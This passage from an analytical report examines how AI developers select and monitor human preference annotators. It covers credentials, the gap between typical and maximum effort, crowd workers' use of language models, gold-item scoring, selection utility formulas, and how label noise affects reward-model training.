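This comparison can't show what education contributes, because the internal group was better educated and better trained. Its members also worked for the company and may have known more about what it wanted. There was also no independent answer key, so even the 4.5% of opposite choices could be mistakes by either group. On 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the groups disagreed, GPT-4 matched the internal group 64% of the time and the outside group 44%. This is slight evidence that the internal group was more accurate, but GPT-4 could have the same preferences as that group without being right.

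A developer could separate the effects of degrees and training by recruiting outsiders with and without degrees and randomly giving half of each group the specialized training. Everyone would then label the same pairs, for which specialists had already determined the correct answers. If training helped both groups equally and the degree added nothing, the developer could stop paying extra for degrees.

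### Domain experts and generalists

The evidence on specialists is even thinner. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare domain experts with generalists on the same preference pairs against an independent answer key. *ResponseRank* (2025) studies how strongly people prefer one answer over another using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers with different levels of expertise labeled answers to 5,323 prompts, with four labels per pair of answers. The same labels could show where more and less expert workers disagree, although they wouldn't show who was right.

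For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs of counseling replies that already had computer-generated preference labels. One agreed with 184 of the labels and the other with 170, and they agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs. If every judgment was a choice between two replies, these figures imply that both therapists rejected the same ten labels. If they had made mistakes independently, they would be expected to share only two or three rejections. The therapists therefore saw something in those pairs that the original labels did not reflect, which may have been a point of clinical practice or a mistake that any attentive reader would notice. Having a few generalists label the same pairs could have shown which it was.

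*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. This strengthens the case for selecting good judges, but it doesn't show that a credential identifies them. Anthropic's 2022 project selected crowd workers from samples of their work, without relying on a diploma, and judged them mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne interprets this as selecting people for their expertise in thinking about complex questions.

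### When a credential stands for knowledge

A credential is most useful when noticing errors takes long training and a guideline or reference page can't supply the missing knowledge. A pharmacy license is good evidence that someone can recognize a dangerous combination of drugs, but little evidence that they can recognize a friendly tone. A law degree is no better than a history degree for judging medical answers.

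Even a relevant credential can exclude most of the people with the necessary knowledge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are pharmacists, and 40 of them can spot dangerous drug combinations, as can 95 of the other 950 applicants, such as nurses and medical students. If the developer hires only pharmacists, 80% of those hired will have the knowledge, but 95 of the 135 applicants who have it will be rejected. A job knowledge test could find people in both groups. If the project needs only 20 annotators, though, starting with the pharmacists is cheaper than testing everyone.

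Some résumés also list skills the applicant doesn't seem to have. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required technical skill in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar", its lowest grade. An independent expert reviewed 60 recorded interviews and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had shown any proficiency. Checking claimed skills may be the best use of an AI interview in hiring annotators, because it tests a specific claim without assuming anything about how well the applicant will label.

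Developers can confirm a professional license with the body that issued it, but that doesn't show whether the holder's knowledge is current. A pharmacist who retired ten years ago may know nothing about a drug approved last year. A few questions about recent drugs would reveal that.

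## Test scores, everyday effort and outside help

An annotator can have the right knowledge, pass a demanding trial and still produce poor labels a month later. The annotator may have tried much harder on the trial than on the ordinary work, or may have got the trial answers from somebody else or a language model.

### What people can do and what they do

Selection researchers distinguish typical performance, what a person does day to day, from maximum performance, what the person can do when briefly observed and trying hard. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two among supermarket cashiers. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that employees were more likely to work at their peak when they knew someone was watching closely, and that the two measures correlated only slightly. A manager who timed the cashiers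 for a few minutes would have learned little about who was fastest over a month.

Later studies mostly found a closer relation. Pooled together, they give a corrected correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance.

Three conditions bring out maximum performance. A qualification trial meets all of them, and long-running annotation work meets them only in part.

| Condition | During a qualification trial | In the hundredth hour of labeling |
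|---|---|---|
| People know that someone is evaluating them | Yes, since the score decides whether they get in | Partly. Software may record their activity, but nobody rechecks most of their labels |
| They accept an instruction to do their best | Yes, if they want the work | Less so. An hourly wage is the same for careful and careless labels |
| The period is short enough to stay focused | Yes, usually an hour or two | No. They have already judged about 2,000 pairs, at three minutes each |

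A difference in effort can reverse the ranking of two applicants. Suppose one matches the answer key on 90% of the pairs she reads carefully, and another on 80%. Both concentrate throughout the trial, so the first scores higher. On the job, the first reads only 60% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, so her agreement rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. The second reads 95% carefully, guesses on the rest, and reaches 78.5%.

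In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson produced such a difference in a laboratory. They had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites, a dull task that required attention to detail. The students worked alone on computers with games and open internet access, while software recorded what they did. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left.

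| | Before the visit | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Output held up after the visit even though effort fell, partly because the students had found more efficient ways to search. The visit also changed who did well. Output during the visit correlated 0.65 with output before it and 0.49 with output after it, while output in the two unwatched periods correlated 0.73, even though those periods were further apart in time. Knowledge of computers and the web correlated 0.50 with output under observation, but 0.33 and 0.25 with output in the unwatched periods. Enjoyment of the task correlated more strongly with output in the unwatched periods than with output under observation.

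Klehe and Anderson's experiment tested students for ninety minutes, so it can't show what happens over months, and it measured speed rather than judgment. In the study by Hata and colleagues, long-serving image checkers stayed about as accurate for months, so quality doesn't have to decline. But people who got bored may have left before they could lower the average. Eight students walked out of Klehe and Anderson's experiment, most of them because it was too boring.

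If the correlation of 0.42 held for annotators, a trial that measured maximum performance perfectly would have a validity of 0.42, and a 30-item trial with a reliability of 0.37 would reach about 0.26. The true figure could be higher or lower. Klehe and Latham (2008) recount in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* that Sackett himself concluded in 2007 that little research had properly addressed the question. Many field studies had measured typical and maximum performance in different ways or at different times, which lowers the correlation for reasons unrelated to effort. Laboratory studies avoid that problem but are too short to measure long-term performance.

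To make a fairer comparison, Klehe and Latham had MBA students rate each other's teamwork on the same scale, once for typical performance and once for a five-day period of maximum performance. Tests of relevant knowledge and skill predicted both, but a measure of motivation predicted only typical performance. In *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), a study of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, general cognitive ability was related to maximum but not typical performance. An employer that relies entirely on skill tests therefore misses part of what determines everyday work.

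Low effort can also be deliberate. *Agricultural Employment Testing* (Billikopf, 1988) describes farm crews on piece rates who agree to pick no faster than a set pace, partly so that the employer won't cut the rate. Some of Dzieza's interviewees had seen time limits tighten as a project went on, which gives annotators like them a similar reason not to show how fast they can work.

### Conscientiousness and integrity tests

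One remedy is to test applicants for diligence. Conscientiousness is the personality trait of being careful, organized and persistent, and employers usually measure it by asking people how well such descriptions fit them. Its revised validity of 0.21 means that the higher scorer of two applicants will be the better performer about 57% of the time. Integrity tests have an average validity of 0.31, but it varies so widely that some employers would gain almost nothing from them.

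Both tests might work better for annotators than for the average employee, because annotators work alone on repetitive material and can skim without anyone noticing. This is inferred from the nature of the job, and there appear to be no published validity studies of these tests on preference annotators.

Faking is a bigger worry. Almost anyone can tell which answer to "I check my work carefully" an employer wants. Campion (2025) notes in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* that self-reported personality has been a weak predictor of job performance, and that both faking and poor self-knowledge distort the scores. Faking affects selection most when an employer accepts few applicants. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants exaggerate enough to get top scores. If the developer accepts 50 people, fakers take a fifth of the places, but if it accepts 20,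 they take half.

Asking for examples may work better. Klehe and Latham measured motivation through structured interviews about what applicants had done in past situations and would do in future ones. In their earlier analysis of 79 interviewees, both kinds of question predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork. An interviewer could ask an applicant for annotation work about the last long, dull task she had to finish, and what she did when her attention slipped. Applicants can also invent stories, and teamwork among MBA students differs greatly from labeling, so this approach is worth trying but unproven.

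A developer can also test persistence directly, as Zhang and colleagues did with their endurance task for people judging summaries. A questionnaire might not have identified those who gave up.

### Language models and unsupervised tests

Applicants usually take annotation tests at home, where they can easily consult a language model. Campion warns that this may leave unsupervised remote assessments open to cheating, and finds that the subject so far has more questions than research answers. Researchers have not established how often a current model would pass a typical annotator screen, but it probably would very often. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4, a model from 2023, came much closer to the experts' summary scores than the carefully screened workers did, and models have improved greatly since then. They can also handle the usual attention and comprehension checks, arguably better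 than people do, according to research cited by Xu and Malkin (2026) in *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

Annotators' use of a model matters even if the model's labels are good. The developer could generate such labels itself for much less money, and it generally pays people because it wants judgments that don't come from a model. If it wants evidence about public opinion, a model's answer is worthless even when it sounds sensible. The usual quality measures could also improve as more annotators relied on a model. For example, a team whose members secretly consulted the same model would have excellent peer agreement.

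The best evidence on how often this happens comes from research participants rather than annotators. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who worked on Prolific with 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time.

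Most of the assistance came from very few people. By Sehgal and colleagues' figures, the top 21 workers averaged about 217 assisted submissions each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is also the format of a preference label. Subjective responses, such as attitudes and preferences, were involved in 55%. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, which is a warning for annotation projects because they can last for weeks and pay specialists well.

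The 1% could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker. A language model classified the submissions, and it agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.76 on a sample of 100. With a rate this low, a few classification errors could shift the estimate noticeably.

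Xu and Malkin found a much worse problem on one platform. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 250 people about drones and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that a model had helped with at least one written answer. The rate was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and their count includes people who only had a model polish their grammar. Still, a difference that large is hard to attribute to measurement error, and it suggests that where a developer recruits may matter more than any countermeasure. Older figures are of little use here. A well-known 2023 estimate, that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used models, came from a summarization task that lent itself to such use.

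### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this with 50 Prolific workers, they found no model use. Fewer than 10% had used a model without this instruction, so the drop could be partly due to chance, but the instruction is easy to add.

Blocking copy and paste reduced model use on Mechanical Turk but also lowered the quality of the data. Xu and Malkin instead recommend recording keystrokes and pasting, which they found relatively reliable for written answers. This intrudes on workers' privacy, and it reveals much less about preference labels, because workers can select an answer without pasting anything.

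Detectors that judge the text itself are unreliable, especially on short answers, and so are people. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had noticed model-written responses from crowd workers, and the sign they mentioned most was an AI-like writing style. The paper describes such signs as unreliable and says that basing decisions on them risks penalizing honest workers and discarding valid data. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. Answers written before ChatGPT's release are useful for testing a detector, because nearly all the ones it flags must be false alarms.

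False alarms matter most where cheating is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of assisted submissions and 5% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 submissions are assisted, it will flag 9 of them and about 50 honest ones, so roughly 85% of its flags will be wrong. If 800 are assisted, it will flag 720 of them and 10 honest ones.

Tracking workers over many submissions is more promising than judging each submission separately. Sehgal and colleagues recommend it because removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of assistance from 1% to 0.4%. Current checks rarely stop these workers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions visibly prohibiting AI. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions.

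Applicants may also share answer keys, or one person may pass the test and let someone else use the account. Reliable figures on either problem are hard to find. To limit and detect leaks, a developer can draw each trial from a large pool of items, add new items regularly, and compare scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. If the average score rises on old items but not on new ones, the key has probably leaked. To detect account sharing, the developer can check identity again after hiring, although this takes staff time and means collecting more personal data.

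A supervised retest covers all three kinds of outside help, but a low retest score is weak evidence of such help, because many honest candidates pass a short trial partly by luck. If everyone who got at least 27 out of 31 in the earlier example answered another 31 questions without help, about one in ten would score 21 or lower. A developer should treat such a score as a reason to collect more evidence, not as grounds for an accusation.

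### Hiring in stages

An ordinary employer has to get most of its information before hiring because mistakes are expensive to undo. Billikopf told California farmers in 1988 that the average wrongful-dismissal suit cost $250,000. Annotation contracts are usually short, and a developer can score the work from the first day, so it can select people in stages. A short screen removes people who don't read the pairs. Those who pass start a paid trial, in which the developer mixes hidden gold items into real work. The developer then keeps or releases each person based on their accumulated results.

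Selection researchers call a trial period of this kind a job tryout. Smith reports that Hunter and Hunter's 1984 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.44 between tryouts and later performance in entry-level jobs, based on 20 correlations. Later research found a much lower correlation for work samples than that meta-analysis did, so its figure for tryouts may also be too high. A tryout has an advantage over a test because few people can keep up a special effort for weeks. But candidates still know they are on probation, and some may relax once it ends.

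Even a very short tryout can help if people work at a steady pace. Billikopf had piece-rate vineyard workers prune for 46 minutes, then compared their speed with their later speed on the job. The test predicted later speed in three of four field studies. He attributed the fourth result to workers' inconsistent pace on the job, which leaves no stable speed to predict.

Workers' relative performance also becomes less consistent over longer periods. Cascio and Aguinis describe a 1990 study of sewing-machine operators in which output in the first month correlated more closely with output in the second month than with output in the fifth. The operators did routine work in a stable setting. Rankings may well shift faster among annotators whose guidelines change every few weeks, which is a good reason to keep measuring them after the trial period.

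### Updating an agreement rate as gold items accumulate

A developer that uses gold items has to combine what it knew at the start with each new result. Suppose the annotators who pass its screen have true agreement rates averaging 80%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. That is roughly the same information as having seen a person label 60 gold items and get 48 right. If the person then gets r of n new gold items right, the updated estimate is

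(48 + r) / (60 + n)

This formula fits the model by Liu and colleagues, in which the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

Suppose 5% of the pairs are gold items and each pair takes three minutes, so an annotator completes one gold item per hour. The developer wants people with a true rate of at least 75%. The table shows results for one annotator who turns out weaker than the screen suggested.

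| Hours worked | Gold items right | Raw score | Updated estimate | Chance that the true rate is below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | None yet | 80% | 16% |
| 20 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 79% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 of 40 | 72.5% | 77% | 31% |
| 100 | 71 of 100 | 71% | 74% | 56% |
| 200 | 142 of 200 | 71% | 73% | 75% |

After a full working week, the odds still favor keeping the annotator. After 100 hours they are about even, and after 200 hours there is a one-in-four chance that releasing the person would be a mistake. Many projects would be over by then. The developer could get the same evidence in half the time by doubling the share of gold items, but then a tenth of the labels it pays for would be on pairs whose answers it already knows.

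Deciding after each small batch makes errors more likely. If a manager looks at each batch of 20 gold items separately and releases anyone who gets fewer than 14 right, an annotator with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 9% chance of failing any one batch, and a 60% chance of failing at least one in ten. If the manager instead waits for all 200 items, the same annotator has less than a 1% chance of ending up with an updated estimate below 75%.

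Waiting also has a drawback when an annotator's effort changes. Someone who did well for 150 hours and then began to skim will keep a respectable average for a long time. The developer can notice the decline sooner by counting only the last 100 gold items, though the estimate will be noisier.

A developer can also use the scores to encourage effort, not only to decide who stays. Liu and colleagues analyzed contracts in which an annotator chooses how carefully to work and the developer pays according to monitored quality. They compared each contract with an ideal one in which the developer sees quality perfectly. When pay rises in proportion to the score, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of monitored items. With only two pay levels, such as a bonus for passing a threshold, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 50 to 200 monitored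 items would cut the shortfall to about 25% of its former size under proportional pay and to about 43% under the threshold. These are theoretical results for large n, but they suggest that a bonus that rises with the score makes better use of the same monitored items than a threshold bonus does.

Both the bonus and the decision to release someone depend on the answer key. The retired pharmacist, who agrees with the researchers on 70% of items, would do worse than the annotator in the table and would probably lose her job within a few months, however carefully she worked. Someone who passed every pair to a language model might well keep the job. Before releasing an annotator, a developer should read a sample of the disagreements and the annotator's reasons for them, and do the same for a few of its highest scorers.

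## What selection is worth when several people label each item

Trials, gold items and retests all cost money that a developer could spend on more labels per item instead. Most employers don't have this choice, because they can't give the same task to several people and take the majority answer. Selection researchers' formulas for the value of a hiring test treat each person's work as separate. An AI developer also has to compare that value with the price of having more people label each item.

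### Taylor and Russell's tables

In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables that estimate the share of new hires who will succeed from the test's validity, the selection ratio and the base rate, which is the share of people who would succeed if the employer hired without the test. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, calls them the first and probably best-known application of utility, or practical value, to personnel selection.

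The base rate depends on what the employer counts as success. The table below applies the method to annotators and shows the share of those accepted who would succeed under three definitions. It uses a validity of 0.33 and the earlier assumption that applicants' true agreement rates average 75%, with a standard deviation of six points.

| Success means a true rate of at least | No test | Top 35% accepted | Top 6% accepted |
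|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| 75% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 81% | 16% | 25% | 36% |

The test changes little if 69% is good enough, because most applicants would have been suitable anyway. If the developer needs 81%, most of the people who pass even a very selective screen will be unsuitable.

Two tests with the same validity can also make different mistakes. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of data with a validity of 0.65. At the same cutoff, one test rejected many people who would have succeeded but accepted almost nobody who would fail. The other also made many mistakes, but all of them were accepting people who would fail. A trial that mainly catches people who don't read the pairs resembles the second test, since a low score predicts failure much better than a high score predicts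 success.

Taylor and Russell's method also treats success as all or nothing. If the standard is 75%, annotators with true rates of 76% and 90% both count as successes, though the second is far more useful.

### The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula

Brogden solved that problem in the 1940s by valuing the amount of performance gained, and Cronbach and Gleser added the cost of testing in 1957. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, present the resulting formula, which for each person hired comes to

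gain = r × z × SD − C / p

Here r is the validity, and z is the average test score of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average. SD is the standard deviation of performance, usually in money, C is the cost of testing one applicant, and p is the selection ratio. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, z is the height of the curve at the cutoff, divided by p. z is then 1.06 when the employer hires 35% of applicants and 1.98 when it hires 6%.

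With a validity of 0.33, accepting 6% of applicants raises average performance by 0.33 × 1.98, or about 0.66 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 0.06 in accuracy, the average rises from 0.75 to about 0.79. Accepting 35% raises it to about 0.77. These results rest on several assumptions:

- The validity of 0.33 is the average for work samples in ordinary jobs. At 0.21 and 0.45, the ends of its credibility interval, accepting 6% would give about 0.775 and 0.80.
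- The 6% is the share of Mechanical Turk workers who passed the screen for judging summaries. That screen did not rank people on a single score.
- The average of 0.75 and the standard deviation of 0.06 are guesses, and "accuracy" assumes that each pair has a correct answer.
- Everyone who receives an offer accepts it. Cabrera and Raju cite evidence that top applicants don't always do so.
- Each extra point on the test predicts the same improvement in performance.

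The last assumption could easily fail for annotators. Suppose a tenth of applicants guess on every pair and the rest all have an accuracy of 77.8%, so the average is again 75%. Using an attention check to remove the guessers raises the average to 77.8% and still leaves 90% of applicants. Accepting only 6% would not raise the average further, because the remaining applicants are all equally accurate.

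The formula also measures the gain over hiring at random, which few developers do. If a developer switches from a screen with a validity of 0.20 to one with a validity of 0.33, accepting 6% of applicants in both cases, accuracy rises by only about 1.5 points. For this reason, the software documented in *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (Gempp, 2026) lets users enter the validity of their existing method.

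### Pooling labels

As in the earlier example of careless annotators, if three people label each item independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority label is right 84% of the time. This triples the cost of labeling, but no realistic screen could do as well. With a validity of 0.33, raising average accuracy to 84% through selection alone would mean accepting fewer than one applicant in 100,000. A developer can also combine the two methods. If selection raises average accuracy to 79%, the majority of three labels is right 89% of the time.

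The 84% figure assumes that one person's mistake on a pair doesn't make another person more likely to make a mistake on it. This is reasonable for lapses of attention but doubtful for preference labels in general, because complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes.

The table compares three groups in which each annotator is 75% accurate overall. In the first, errors are independent. In the second, everyone is 95% accurate on half of the pairs and 55% accurate on the rest. In the third, everyone makes the same mistake on a fifth of the pairs, perhaps by choosing the longer answer when it is worse, and is about 94% accurate on the others.

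| Labels per pair | Independent errors | Half the pairs are hard | Same mistake on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 11 | 97% | 82% | 80% |

Pooling more people's labels raises accuracy slowly on hard pairs and not at all on pairs where everyone makes the same mistake, which is why accuracy in the last column cannot exceed 80%.

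Voting can make labels worse. Suppose a fluent answer overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, and only 30% of annotators notice. A majority of three will be right only 22% of the time, and adding voters lowers the figure further.

### How selection can spread a shared error

A screen that rewards resemblance can make shared errors more common. For example, one group of applicants might wrongly prefer long answers, another confident answers, and a third answers that flatter the user. If each habit causes mistakes on a different fifth of the pairs, and each group is about 94% accurate on the rest, all three groups have an overall accuracy of 75%.

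A team with one person of each kind gets 92% of majority votes right, because when one person's bad habit leads to a wrong label, the other two can usually outvote them. A team of three people who all prefer long answers gets 79% right.

Suppose the researcher who wrote the answer key also prefers long answers but makes no other mistakes. Applicants with the same habit will match the key on 95% of pairs, while applicants of the other two kinds will match it on only 57.5%. Any sensible pass mark will admit the first kind and reject the others. The accepted annotators will then agree with one another on about 91% of pairs, so they will also do well on the peer check. The screen will appear to have worked on every routine measure of quality, even though it selected the worse team.

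In a study of summary judges, Zhang and colleagues found that agreement can be high without obvious expertise. When three researchers did the same endurance task as the screened workers, the highest kappa between any two researchers was 0.27, compared with 0.55 between any two workers. The workers may have been more careful, or they may have shared a simpler idea of what makes a summary good, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

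A developer can reduce the risk by having people with different habits write the answer key together. When disagreement is legitimate, a majority vote discards the minority's view without correcting any error.

### What a more accurate label is worth

When developers buy labels to train a reward model, how much the model can learn from each one depends on p, the probability that the label matches the one a perfectly careful judge would have recorded. Right and wrong labels push the model's scores in opposite directions, so the model learns from the surplus of right labels over wrong ones. Among 100 labels, that surplus is 50 when p is 0.75 and 58 when p is 0.79, which is 1.16 times as large. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so getting the same improvement by buying more labels at p = 0.75 takes 1.16², or 1.35, times as many.

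This can be derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the probability that a careful judge chooses the first is about 1/2 + d/4, where d is the difference in scores. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, they reduce this to

1/2 + (2p − 1) × d/4

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Here it is the square of the slope, (2p − 1)²/16, divided by the variance of a single label, 1/4. The information per label is therefore proportional to (2p − 1)². Raising accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79 adds as much information as collecting about a third more labels, and raising it to 0.77 adds as much as collecting about 17% more.

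In the coin-flip model by Liu and colleagues, an annotator with accuracy p reads a share 2p − 1 of the pairs carefully. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.75 reads half the pairs carefully, and one with an accuracy of 0.79 reads 58% of them carefully.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method for training on unreliable labels that uses the same factor. The method, Robust DPO, is a version of direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. If a share ε of labels is wrong, Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of the errors and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, which equals 2p − 1. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, dividing by 0.5 restores the signal but also doubles the random error, so training needs four times as many labels to average it out. When half of them are wrong, the divisor is zero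 and the model can learn nothing from them.

Four more points of accuracy are worth 60% more labels when the starting accuracy is 0.65, but only 24% more when it is 0.85. The *Guide* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, while Liu and colleagues cite work that found rates above 20% in many datasets. A starting accuracy of 0.75 is therefore plausible but somewhat pessimistic.

The gain is also larger on clear pairs. If a careful judge would choose the first answer 95% of the time, raising annotators' accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79 improves the estimate of the difference in scores as much as collecting about 48% more labels, compared with about a third more for close pairs.

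### Experiments with wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much wrong labels matter when training reward models. The study used Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 answer pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. In theory, swapping a share s multiplies the signal by 1 − 2s, so the average score gap between the better and worse answers should halve when s is 25%. It halved at 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The theory is about right on average, but the result depends on the model.

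Accuracy on unseen pairs changed much less. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, although by the formula this loses as much information as throwing away 36% of the data. With so many pairs, losing that much information apparently made little difference. In a large project, a gain equivalent to a third more labels may therefore barely improve accuracy.

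*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used a much smaller dataset, with fewer than 9,000 training examples. It replaced some labels with random ones, some of which were still correct by chance.

| Labels replaced at random | Information left, by the formula | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 56% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
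| 75% | 6% | 72.2% | 59.7% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard collections of test pairs for reward models. The loss on RewardBench is larger than in Wu's experiment, possibly because losing information does more harm when the dataset is small, though the models and tests also differed. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The same experiment tested a milder error, in which annotators chose the right answer but misjudged by one step how much better it was. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label was off by one step. A developer selecting annotators for this kind of project should probably worry more about whether they choose the right answer than about how accurately they rate the difference.

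Two more theoretical papers have similar results. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), noisier comparisons led to worse choices. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels differed from their error-free versions, and the scaling trend found with clean labels still appeared. But the paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons. Collecting more labels can therefore make up for random errors, but it costs more.

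Errors with a pattern do more damage than random ones. Wu also swapped every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps. The smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Swapping a random 30% changed 20% of the rankings, and swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Annotators are most likely to share mistakes on close pairs, so the labels on those pairs can have a serious problem even when the overall error rate is low.

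Random labeling errors can also strengthen a shared habit, such as favoring longer answers. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped. The model relied more on length as the evidence about quality weakened.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that more labels don't always make up for worse ones. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs hardly improved the reward model, while adding pairs that had gone through human and automated checks improved it steadily. If the unchecked labels had contained only independent errors, 12 million of them should have helped. Some of their errors probably had a pattern, or the pairs may have added little new information.

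### One label on many pairs

A developer with money for 30,000 labels can put three on each of 10,000 pairs or one on each of 30,000. If a perfect label carries one unit of information, a label with 75% accuracy carries 0.25, so three on separate pairs carry 0.75. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three on a single pair is 84% accurate and carries 0.47 units. Distinguishing unanimous votes from split ones raises this to 0.52. For training, putting one label on each pair is therefore more than 40% better, provided new pairs cost little to produce.

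One label per pair appears to be the usual practice. *ResponseRank* randomly kept one of the four labels on each pair to imitate typical data collection.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two approaches on human preference labels with a fixed budget. The nearest evidence comes from search engines. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models with the same total number of labels, spread over all the queries or concentrated on half, a third or a quarter of them. The models ranked results best when each query had only one label. But the extra labels marked other relevant passages instead of rechecking the first one, so the result supports the general case for variety but provides little evidence about correcting mistakes.

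Repeated labels make more sense where each answer has to be right. An error in a gold item's answer counts against every annotator who is given that item, so it is worth paying five people to settle the answer. A developer also needs more than one annotator to label some of the items, to learn how often annotators disagree and on which topics.

### When screening pays for itself

At $15 an hour and three minutes a pair, a label costs $0.75, close to the $0.67 that *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites for a commercial annotation service. If a selected annotator's label is worth 1.35 ordinary ones, it saves the developer about 26 cents. The saving falls to about 12 cents when 35% of applicants are accepted. Dividing the cost of screening by the saving per label gives the number of labels an annotator must produce before the screen pays for itself.

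| Screen | Cost per accepted annotator | Labels to break even | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, at the wages they paid | $42.80 | About 165 | 8 |
| The same screen at $15 an hour | $214 | About 820 | 41 |
| 30-item trial, 6% accepted | $375 | About 1,440 | 72 |
| 30-item trial, 35% accepted | $64 | About 515 | 26 |

All four rows assume a validity of 0.33. If a 30-item trial reaches only 0.20, which is realistic for such a short test, accepting 6% breaks even only after about 2,500 labels, or 125 hours of work.

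The hourly wage does not affect the result for the two trials, because a trial item costs as much as an ordinary label. A stricter pass mark takes longer to pay off because the developer must test almost 17 applicants for each one it accepts, instead of three. At a validity of 0.33, accepting 6% of applicants is better only if each annotator will produce more than about 2,300 labels.

Gempp's software can also calculate a break-even validity, the lowest validity at which a test covers its cost. For the 30-item trial with 6% accepted, this break-even validity is about 0.25 if each annotator produces 2,000 labels and 0.05 if each produces 10,000. On a long project even a poor test pays for itself, so the developer should find out how long annotators stay before spending much on improving the test.

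Putting a money value on performance has long been the weak part of these calculations. According to Roach, Cronbach and Gleser considered estimating costs the "Achilles' Heel" of the method. The usual approach is to ask supervisors what a worker at the 85th percentile is worth compared with an average one, but Cabrera and Raju report that their answers vary widely. As a shortcut, Hunter and Schmidt suggested in 1982 that one standard deviation of performance is worth between 40% and 70% of average salary. The information formula gives a similar figure for annotators. Labels at an accuracy of 0.81 are worth 54% more than labels at 0.75, and labels at 0.69 are worth 42% less, so one standard deviation is worth about 48% of what the developer pays for labeling.

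The developer makes these savings only if it would otherwise have bought the extra labels. A team with more data than its reward model can use saves nothing by making each label more informative. For a project of a few days, a cheap attention check followed by extra labels is usually better. A longer screen makes sense when annotators will stay for several weeks, or when suitable prompts are scarce and the developer can't easily produce more pairs.

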